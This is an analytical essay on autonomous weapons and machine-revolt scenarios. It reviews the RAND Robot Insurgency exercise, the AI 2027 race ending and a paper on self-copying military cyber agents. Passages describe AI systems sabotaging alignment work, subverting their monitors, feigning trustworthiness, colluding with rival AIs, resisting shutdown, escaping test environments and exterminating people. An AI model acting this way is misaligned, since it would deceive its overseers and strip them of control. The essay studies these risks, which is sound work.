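# The "robot revolution" scenario: could autonomous weapons become a catastrophic threat to humanity?

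## What autonomous weapons are and what "robot revolution" means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. "Robot revolution" is the popular name for a much older fear, that machines will one day turn on the people who made them. Some researchers think armed machines could become a catastrophic threat to humanity because they expect AI systems far more intelligent than people, with goals of their own. Others fear weapons that work exactly as a government or a terrorist intends. Many military analysts worry more about faulty machines and wars that start by accident. These people often misunderstand one another because "autonomous" covers several kinds of weapon and "robot revolution" covers several kinds of event.

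### How much a human decides

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense. The 2023 version of its directive covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including those that an operator supervises and can override (DefenseScoop, 2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same words. The ICRC explains that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to hit. The person who launches the weapon therefore does not choose the particular target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

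Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) found none that had been agreed in international forums, and in August 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still urging states not to weaken the definition in a UN expert group's draft report.

Most writers sort weapons by where a person stands in the "loop" of decisions that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, works this way in the field, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones, but the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort (the source is a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive). Such a weapon is not autonomous in the sense used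 here, and neither is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target that a person picked.

With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only stop it. Phalanx, a gun on US warships that shoots down incoming missiles, fits this category best. The crew switches it on, it detects and fires at missiles within seconds, and the crew can switch it off.

When a human is out of the loop, no one can approve or stop the attack. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, cruises over an area, searches for radar signals, checks whether they come from friend or foe, and dives on the enemy transmitter. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If it is, autonomous weapons have existed for more than thirty years.

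The definition of a fully autonomous weapon is disputed. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns for a ban, argued in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's shield against rockets, do not qualify because they operate locally, are defensive, do not target people, and need a human to switch them on in an emergency. He considers the Harpy a borderline case. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), instead classifies Phalanx and Iron Dome as "out of the loop" because no human can monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. The entry also treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as one of degree, which seems right because an off switch is more useful the more time a human has to reach it.

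The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. The Pentagon treats a weapon as "semi-autonomous", roughly its term for human in the loop, as long as a person has selected the target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular tank formation. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm (many drones that coordinate with each other, with nobody steering each one) at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether a person has still selected the targets.

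Hardware alone also doesn't determine how autonomous a weapon is. Anduril has marketed the Altius as able to run a whole mission alone, with the operator "on the loop". In practice, its design and operating procedures keep the operator in the loop, but an army can change a procedure much faster than it can build a new drone.

### What weapons in use can do

People may still control an unmanned weapon remotely. In spring 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without Ukrainian infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* also cites a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, which noted that people steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable operation in December 2024. CSIS concluded that full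 autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, but it found terminal guidance in regular use, in which a pilot picks the target and software flies the drone the last stretch. This alone raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, mainly because the drone no longer needs a steady radio link or a very good pilot.

Several later claims suggest otherwise. Analysts told the BBC that crews launch Ukraine's Hornet drones towards an area over 100 miles away, and that the drones identify and track Russian vehicles by themselves (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, but describes a drone that an operator guides to an area, where it searches for and identifies its target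 independently. If nobody approves the attack that follows, that drone is an autonomous weapon by the definition above, so part of the dispute is about what "autonomous" means.

Ukrainian intelligence has claimed since early 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U can find and attack targets without an operator. The most detailed evidence concerns a small drone that exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Ukrainian officers and specialists examined the wreckage and concluded that the drone carried an experimental AI targeting system. Operators had sent it to the area, and the software picked the exact target.

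Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of the same investigation, reports that the drones had no antennas for remote control. This is weak evidence of autonomy, because a drone on a preprogrammed route needs none either. The images and code that Ukrainian specialists read from an unencrypted module are stronger evidence. The specialists concluded from these that someone had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst, said that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone of this kind. However, the physical evidence came through one side in the war, and the two drones that the American reporters saw were duds from earlier attacks.

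The public record is thinner for the Middle East. Iron Dome is a confirmed case of automated defence, and Sharkey cites one report that the Harop, a relative of the Harpy, destroyed air defences in Syria in May 2019. Just Security says that in the Iran war AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon is fired, but this is different from a weapon choosing its own target. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, lists Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where autonomous capabilities have raised concern, but it doesn't describe a case. In August, an ICRC official told Al-Monitor (2026) that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield".

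An older case from Libya is still cited as the first autonomous attack on people, and it may have been, but nobody has shown that it was. In 2021 a UN Security Council report described how Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in 2020. According to Just Security, the drones attacked without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. As with the missing antennas in Zaporizhzhia, the missing link doesn't settle the question, because terminal guidance also works without a link once a person has chosen the target.

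### From R.U.R. to the ethics of war

The word "robot" and the story of the robot uprising both come from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers made in a factory revolt and kill almost everyone. Čapek took the word from the Czech for forced labour, and his robots rebel much as an oppressed class might. In *The Terminator* (1984), the rebel is Skynet, a military computer network that turns on humanity and starts a nuclear war. The military setting matters for the later debate because people give Skynet control of weapons before it rebels, so it does not have to seize them.

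By 2009, serious books on war were discussing the idea. P. W. Singer, an American defence analyst, devoted a chapter of *Wired for War* to the prospect of a robot revolt, and Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots*, published the same year, examined the law and ethics of autonomous weapons. The film has continued to come up in discussions of these weapons. Sharkey felt he had to tell his readers that autonomous weapons are not self-aware "Terminator" robots plotting to take over. Rzeczpospolita reports that after the Zaporizhzhia strike, the colonel in charge of the city's air defence said that in a few years we will be living in that film, because machines are making the decision to strike.

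### Four different events

The colonel's remark runs together things that are worth keeping apart. People use "robot revolution", or the Terminator, for at least four events:

1. A weapon malfunctions. A sensor or a program fails, and the weapon attacks something that nobody wanted to attack. Sharkey's example is a targeting computer that takes a hot dog stand for a tank.
2. An outsider hijacks it. Someone breaks into the weapon's software, or feeds it false signals, and turns it to his own ends.
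3. A human ruler uses obedient machines against people. Nothing is wrong with the weapons. They do what their owner wants, and the owner wants a massacre or a permanent dictatorship.
4. An AI system pursues its own goal by force.

Only the last is a machine revolt, meaning AI systems using force against people in pursuit of goals no human gave them. It differs from the other cases in whose purpose the violence serves. A malfunction serves no one's purpose, while hijackers and rulers use force for human purposes. If an AI system broke into a country's drones to further a goal of its own, that would be a machine revolt even though it would look like a hijacking.

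By this test, the Zaporizhzhia strike does not count as a robot revolution, even if every Ukrainian finding is correct. Someone trained software to find propane tanks, and an army sent the drone to a petrol station, where it searched for them. The drone picked the exact target, but it did so for a purpose that people had set.

The distinction matters in practice because a safeguard against one danger may not work against another. Better testing helps prevent malfunctions but does not stop a tyrant whose weapons work perfectly. Keeping intruders out of a weapon's software does not help if the software's own goal is the problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes similar distinctions for AI in general: harm that people intend, harm from accidents in complex organisations, and harm from "rogue" AI systems that escape control. It also includes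 competitive pressure, which may lead rival armies to field weapons they do not trust because they expect the other side to do so.

### What a machine revolt would need

The robot revolution argument requires a goal-directed system, meaning one that chooses actions by how well they bring about some outcome. Such a system doesn't have to be conscious or angry. A chess program, for example, is goal-directed within the small world of the game and doesn't need feelings to play. Popular accounts, however, usually describe the machines as sentient. *Weapons powered by artificial intelligence pose a frontier risk* (Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, World Economic Forum, 2021) recalls warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about "sentient AIs" that take over.

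It also requires misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users intended. Unlike a malfunctioning system, which does its job badly, a misaligned one may be very good at pursuing a goal nobody meant to give it. Real cases can fall in between, and the two may look the same from outside for a while. If misalignment leads AI systems to act outside anyone's control, and control is hard or impossible to regain, researchers call this loss of control.

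Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The software in today's drones is neither. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted by UNN, describes it as a computing system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the flight path to match. It could not plan a campaign or want one. A machine revolt, if one ever came, would therefore probably begin with a much more general AI system outside the weapons, which would matter because that system could take control of them.

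### Catastrophic and existential

Finally, global catastrophic risks and existential risks differ in scale. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide, and writers often set the threshold at about ten million deaths. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize that humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, and they count a permanent dystopia as one, along with extinction.

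Killing ten million people is very far from causing human extinction. It would be among the worst events in history, but would kill about one in eight hundred people alive today. The Black Death killed some 200 million people, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, when the world's population was far smaller, and humanity recovered. So even if autonomous weapons could kill tens of millions in a war, it would not follow that they could cause extinction. For that, the killing would have to reach nearly everyone, including people in remote places of no military interest, and continue after it no longer served any war aim. There is no reason to expect a malfunction to continue like that. A ruler would seldom want to kill everyone he could rule, but he might want a permanent dictatorship, which could count as an existential catastrophe with far fewer deaths.

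Writers on autonomous weapons do not always say whether they mean the weapons that armies have now or machines that revolt. Effoduh calls the weapons a "frontier risk", unlikely but with very large effects, and lists a "human existential crisis in the age of machine sentience" among the possible results. He later grants that they may not pose an apparent catastrophic risk like that of COVID-19 or climate change. Both statements can be true only if the existential crisis comes from a machine revolt and the comparison with COVID-19 is about current weapons.

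## Scenarios in which armed machines turn on people

Anyone who describes how a machine revolt would happen has to specify details that a general warning about killer robots can leave vague: which system acts, what its aim is, how it gets weapons or something that works as a weapon, why the people who could switch it off fail, and how the story ends. Three scenarios from 2025 are detailed enough to compare on these points. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran one as an exercise for officials and analysts. A group of forecasters wrote another as a story. Two researchers at the Australian National University argued for the third in a paper about cyber weapons.

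### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025 RAND began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reported the results that October. Over two months, four groups each played it once, for two hours and without preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. They heard a briefing, debated the options and recommended a course of action to the President. The fictional crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world whose politics, technology and vulnerabilities are otherwise much like those of 2025.

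The fifty players in the four groups were 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth group, which had no analysts, while the third group had one official and nine junior analysts. So the results show how people in and around American security policy reason about such a crisis, but only one group looked much like a real committee.

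In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, there are disruptions across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks in other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to recommend a response. Their options include military action against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems.

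The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) that nobody controls. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

At first, the attack could be an ordinary hijacking by a government or terrorists. Later it looks like a machine revolt, but as long as nobody knows the motives, the agents could still be carrying out an instruction somebody once gave them. Players noticed this and asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

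The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and the responses were incompatible. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war requiring a forceful response to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They would want a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably including China. They would need China's help very quickly against a rogue AI, to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close technical cooperation, so wrongly blaming China in the first turn might start a war with the country whose help the Americans would need in the second.

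Some measures made sense whoever the attacker was. Players wanted to strengthen defences around infrastructure and military communications, and to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles, but did not know how. In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could shut down such machines on a wide scale. They would have preferred to switch off only the riskiest, but they did not know which those were and doubted that even this was possible. Private companies own and run the machines, and many may come from abroad. Some players thought an off switch would have to be a physical part of each machine, presumably because an intruder who controls the software could disable a software switch.

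After the second briefing, players in every run wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government might be unable to coordinate its response. Players in two groups could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy suspect machines, while others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

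The players also had no idea how to read the agents' intentions. A government needs some guess about what an opponent wants in order to deter it or bargain with it. The players asked for research on what might motivate a rogue AI, so that they could at least try to communicate with it.

None of this shows how likely such a crisis is. Smith and colleagues built the exercise around loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, and they write that it is unclear how such a loss would happen. Their scenario starts after the agents have escaped control. Rich Girven, co-author of a later report in the series, writes that the goal of these exercises "is not prediction but preparedness." The fictional attack is set in late 2025 or early 2026. That period has passed without such an attack, but this is not evidence against the exercise, because it was not a prediction.

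RAND's *Infinite Potential* series also covers crises in which people do the harm. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises with 119 participants about the misuse of AI to make new biological threats. In the seven games of the series' report on "societal warfare", China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. RAND has therefore run the robot insurgency scenario fewer times than either of these.

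### The race ending of *AI 2027*

RAND's players never learn what the agents want or how the crisis ends. *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors, describes both. They published it in April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its two endings split at a single decision, and in the "race" ending, AI systems kill nearly everyone. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the scenario their best guess, but only one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

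The most important system is Agent-4, which belongs to a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of it are doing AI research at about fifty times human speed. In the story, Agent-4 is misaligned because OpenBrain trains it mainly to succeed at tasks and can check its honesty only in a few areas. It aims, roughly, to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down.

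Officials have had doubts since August. The President wonders whether it is safe to connect such systems to military command networks, and OpenBrain reassures him. A small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. They mainly fear that it will escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary, and they agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

Agent-4 doesn't escape. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work on preventing misalignment, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

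Governments give Agent-5 weapons, so it never has to steal them. It first makes itself useful, and by the end of 2027 military leaders, cabinet officials and members of Congress consult it directly. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, including drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons within a few months that can resist China's. The generals overcome their discomfort and take humans out of the loop. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. By then, the American and Chinese systems have agreed to support each other against the humans.

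The arms build-up needs factories, so both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual regulations do not apply. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. They also make weapons and consumer goods, but most of their capacity goes into building more factories. Even without trade with the ordinary economy, the robot economy would double in about a year.

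In one scenario, the United States and China have swarms of insect-sized drones and new missiles in 2029, and they make peace. Under the deal, a single AI designed by the two countries' AIs replaces them both. It is meant to help both nations flourish, but it serves the aims of the AIs that designed it, and it has no rival. In mid-2030 it needs the land where people live for its factories, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons within hours and uses drones to hunt down the few survivors.

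In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 takes so long to seize power because it has little reason to hurry. It could perhaps stage an open coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still shut it down. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason in their notes to the scenario that a few years' delay would do the AI very little harm, while it could lose everything in a failed attempt against people who still have nuclear weapons, so it waits until it cannot lose. Meanwhile, it has subverted the monitoring, much of which it designed. The people with the power to shut it down see cures for diseases and rising incomes, and they trust it more with each week that passes without treachery.

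A system that waits to revolt until it is certain of success would behave just like a trustworthy one until the last moment. This answers the common objection that people would notice a revolt in time. It also makes the scenario hard to test, because years of good behaviour would be little evidence that a system is trustworthy.

The handover of weapons is the most convincing part of the scenario because it requires only that leaders fear a foreign rival more than they fear their own AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. Instead, it uses ordinary lobbying, done very well, to promote a conclusion that many officials already hold.

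AI 2027 also argues for its robot economy, although less strongly. It compares the change to the conversion of American industry in the Second World War and assumes that superintelligent planners would manage it about five times faster. It also estimates that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggests that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself at a similar rate. But a car factory buys steel, chips and machine tools from many other factories, so its output by weight is weak evidence of how fast the whole supply chain could copy itself.

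The case for the final killing is much weaker. It depends on Agent-4 caring hardly at all about people, but "AI 2027" treats this as uncertain and calls it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about human well-being to some extent. Even a little concern could matter a great deal, because killing everyone would only save the AI some trouble. According to the scenario's notes, it could spare the Earth and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead.

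Others doubt that the killing would work. *My response to AI 2027*, a July 2025 essay, objects that human defences would have advanced along with everything else. In the scenario, cancer and ageing have been cured by early 2029, so the essay argues that by mid-2030 people would surely wear devices that protect them in real time against infections and poisons. It admits that this does not deal with mosquito-sized killer drones. A deeper difficulty is that a single AI in the scenario controls the factories that would make the devices. The objection is strong only if people have defences that the AI did not design and cannot disable.

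Kokotajlo and Lifland are also unsure about their decision to keep Agent-4 in its data centre. They think an AI that people already trust would lose more than it gained by escaping, but copies outside could act faster, without anyone's approval. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) departs from the original story in mid-2026 and instead describes a more chaotic future in which rogue AI systems replicate.

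The other ending of *AI 2027* is happier, but the people whom the machines obey still pose a danger. OpenBrain goes back to systems that people can monitor and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. The committee now has "power over the fate of humanity", in the words of the scenario's summary, and uses it largely well.

### Cyber weapons that nobody can recall

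In *AI 2027*, people die only after AI becomes superintelligent. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a deadly threat that does not require superintelligence. MAICAs are AI software that a state builds to autonomously plan and carry out cyberattacks. Dubber and Lazar expect the world to face such weapons long before superintelligent AI threatens anyone.

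Dubber and Lazar argue that a single rogue tank or drone would be more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe, because it could do only limited damage before it ran out of fuel or ammunition or needed repairs. Software needs no such supplies, and it can copy itself. They think AI safety researchers and military ethicists have both missed this difference. In their view, the safety researchers have shown that a catastrophe is conceivable without explaining how a misaligned system would do the damage, while the ethicists have concentrated on physical robots and on who is to blame when they kill.

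States have two reasons to build these agents. Many already launch or threaten cyberattacks on power, fuel and water supplies, because the prospect of mass civilian suffering puts pressure on an enemy government. An autonomous agent could also serve as a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys a country's leadership or cuts the country off from the internet. This would appeal especially to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. If several states want such agents, each has a reason to field its own early, perhaps before testing it properly.

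Control could then fail because a state releases an agent that goes beyond its mission, or because an agent escapes from its development environment. The second route has become less speculative since the paper appeared, because OpenAI's models have escaped their testing environments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Once outside, the agent could have copies on machines in many countries. Surviving copies could replace those that defenders destroy, and nobody could be certain of having found them all. Dubber and Lazar think that full removal could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

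The story has no clear end. The agent stays hidden in the network, is active only now and then, and occasionally attacks power, water or fuel supplies. If it is still pursuing the targets its makers gave it, it is closer to a spreading minefield than to a machine revolt. It would be rebelling only if its aims had also changed, and the argument does not depend on that.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections, one of which is that autonomous software is too fragile to survive without human help, especially against opponents who try to deceive it. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because data travels in standard formats. In 2017 two fairly simple programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world and did more than 14 billion dollars of damage, although neither could adapt to its surroundings. This is good evidence that software can spread very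 fast, but weaker evidence that it could cause a catastrophe, because the damage was mostly economic and the victims recovered.

Another objection is that large AI models are too bulky to copy themselves unnoticed. Dubber and Lazar point to several data thefts in which intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone stopped them. However, after the data has been moved, an agent also has to keep running on somebody's hardware. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model split across distant machines would be slow and easier to detect, but they call this an engineering problem and expect well-funded states to solve it within a few years.

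Dubber and Lazar doubt the last objection, that governments could simply ban these weapons. A state cannot prove what cyber weapons it has without revealing the vulnerabilities they exploit, and code spreads more easily than nuclear material. Hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, for example, leaked and soon reached criminals. Dubber and Lazar would rather governments keep such agents away from proxy groups, improve detection, separate critical networks from one another and preserve manual controls. RAND's players similarly asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care.

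The death toll is the least developed part of the argument. Dubber and Lazar define "catastrophic risk" as events of low or unknown probability with enormous losses. They put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end, though it killed roughly 230,000 people, far below the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. To kill ten million, an agent would probably have to keep power and water off for a long time in many places at once, while engineers failed to restore them by hand. Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how long such failures would have to last or how many people would die, and they do not claim that the agents could cause human extinction.

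In 2025 they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought such an agent still lacked reliable performance on long tasks, integration of existing tools, and a way to run a model covertly across many machines.

### What the scenarios share

| | Smith and colleagues | *AI 2027*, race ending | Dubber and Lazar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System that acts | AI agents of unknown origin | One company's AI and its successors | A state's cyber weapon |
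| Aim | Unknown | Its own growth and safety | The targets its makers set |
| Source of force | Hacked vehicles, drones and factories | Weapons and factories that governments provide | The software itself |
| What fails | Attribution and shutdown | Monitoring, and the will to stop | Removal of every copy |
| End | Open | Near-total killing in 2030 | Lasting attacks on infrastructure |

Rivalry between states makes each scenario worse. In RAND's exercise, suspicion of China hinders the cooperation needed to deal with a rogue AI. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using a suspect system because a pause might let China win. In the cyber scenario, competition pushes states to field weapons too early. The role of rivalry is easier to believe than most other steps in these scenarios because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what goes on inside a machine.

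The off switch also fails in each scenario, but for different reasons. A physical switch on every delivery robot would have helped RAND's players. It would do nothing in *AI 2027*, where the people in charge have an emergency shutdown but don't want to use it. It also wouldn't help much against software with copies on machines that nobody has identified.

Each scenario also takes an important step for granted. Smith and colleagues assume that the agents have already escaped. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the AI is nearly indifferent to people and that its plan to kill them goes almost perfectly. Dubber and Lazar give reasons their agent would be hard to remove, but they don't show that its attacks would kill millions.

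The best-argued parts of these scenarios cannot be joined into one strong case, because the scenarios rest on different assumptions. RAND's exercise uses roughly the technology of 2025, while the race ending depends on superintelligence that runs its own factories. Dubber and Lazar's agent might be almost impossible to remove, but it has no aim that would lead it to build an army of robots or hunt down survivors. Together the scenarios show several ways in which people could lose control of dangerous software, but they do not provide an argued path from today's weapons to human extinction.

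This particular story is very unlikely to come true because it has so many steps. Kokotajlo and colleagues would agree, since they compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. But that doesn't show that the general danger is small, because many different sequences of events might lead to the same outcome. Rejecting the special economic zones or the sham treaty does not rule out other ways an AI could gain power.

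None of the three scenarios begins with a battlefield robot rebelling. In RAND's exercise, the agents have hacked the drones and vehicles. In *AI 2027*, drones kill only at the end, after people have already lost. Dubber and Lazar think a lone rogue weapon would soon run out of supplies.

AI companies seem to expect something similar. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story from October, reports that their executives are preparing for a disaster that would most likely be a cyberattack. Runaway AI agents or a person misusing a model might cause it, and it might shut down financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

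If cyberattacks do come first, governments may get a warning before AI can do anything worse. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI that masters hacking would force governments to face hard security questions, so some regulation might already exist by the time AI can help make biological weapons. That depends on governments understanding what has happened to them. In RAND's exercise, the cyberattack killed 26 people, and for a week the players could not tell whether an AI or China was responsible.

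## Why a superintelligent system might harm people, on purpose or by accident

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone because it needs the land for factories. The reasoning behind stories like this is older than any AI system now in use. It depends only on the machine being very capable and having a goal that gives no weight to human welfare.

The starting point is an argument by Irving John Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. A machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by stating that human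 survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (as quoted on Bookmate, an e-book site). Later writers have mostly questioned why such a machine would be docile.

### The argument in six steps

Most of the rest comes from four works. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) are short papers, by an American computer scientist and a philosopher then at Oxford. The other two are books: *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Put together, the argument runs like this:

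1. People will eventually build a machine that outthinks them in nearly every field. This is Good's premise.
2. The machine will be goal-directed. Omohundro thinks that any system able to improve itself will end up this way.
3. Intelligence alone will not give the machine good goals, as Bostrom argues.
4. Its makers do not know how to give it exactly the goals they intend. Russell presses this point, and Yudkowsky and Soares press it harder.
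5. Whatever its goal, the machine will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gains resources. Omohundro and Bostrom both argue for this.
6. People can switch the machine off or change its goal, and they use resources that it could use. So it will often have a reason to act against them.

If all six hold, a superintelligent machine would probably do people serious harm unless its makers had first got its goals right. Whether it could overpower people and whether present systems behave this way are separate questions.

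It is not obvious that the machine will be goal-directed, and Omohundro supports this claim with an argument from economics. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person would drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever being better off by his own standards. A machine that can rewrite its own software has a reason to find and remove such inconsistencies. Once it has done so, it behaves as if it were maximising a single score, which economists call a utility function.

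Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro. He notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little from them if it never meets a clever bookmaker or declines to bet. So the pressure Omohundro describes may be real but weak. A more ordinary reason to expect goal-directed machines is that customers want AI that can finish long and difficult tasks, and a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles until the task is done is already largely goal-directed.

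The argument depends most on the claim about makers and goals. Russell objects to the usual way of building AI, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine optimises it. Like King Midas, designers may get exactly what they asked for and regret it, and a more capable machine would pursue a badly chosen objective more thoroughly. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is worse because nobody writes the goals of a modern AI system. They say people grow these systems rather than craft them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and the resulting goals may differ from the ones the trainers intended. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar carries energy, but people went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a machine's goals could also drift after training, as people gain and lose goals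 over a lifetime.

The comparison with evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a liking for another. It is much weaker evidence of how far a machine's goals would be from the intended ones, because AI companies, unlike evolution, inspect their systems and correct them during development, though imperfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. For that to happen, its goals would have to be incompatible with human survival, which is a much larger error than differing somewhat from what its makers wanted.

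### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A system far cleverer than a human could therefore devote itself to something stupid, though many people find this hard to believe. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine might use great skill of this kind only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Getting better at planning would help it count faster or more accurately, but would give it no reason to stop.

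One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that moral facts might exist, and even that they might motivate anyone who fully understood them. He replies with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on any other day. Parfit argues that he is irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning around his preference. Similarly, a machine could lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires and still be extremely good at achieving its goals, so it could harm people who were in its way.

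In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in this universe, both as idealised designs and as physically possible machines. One such idealised design is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that is too demanding to build.

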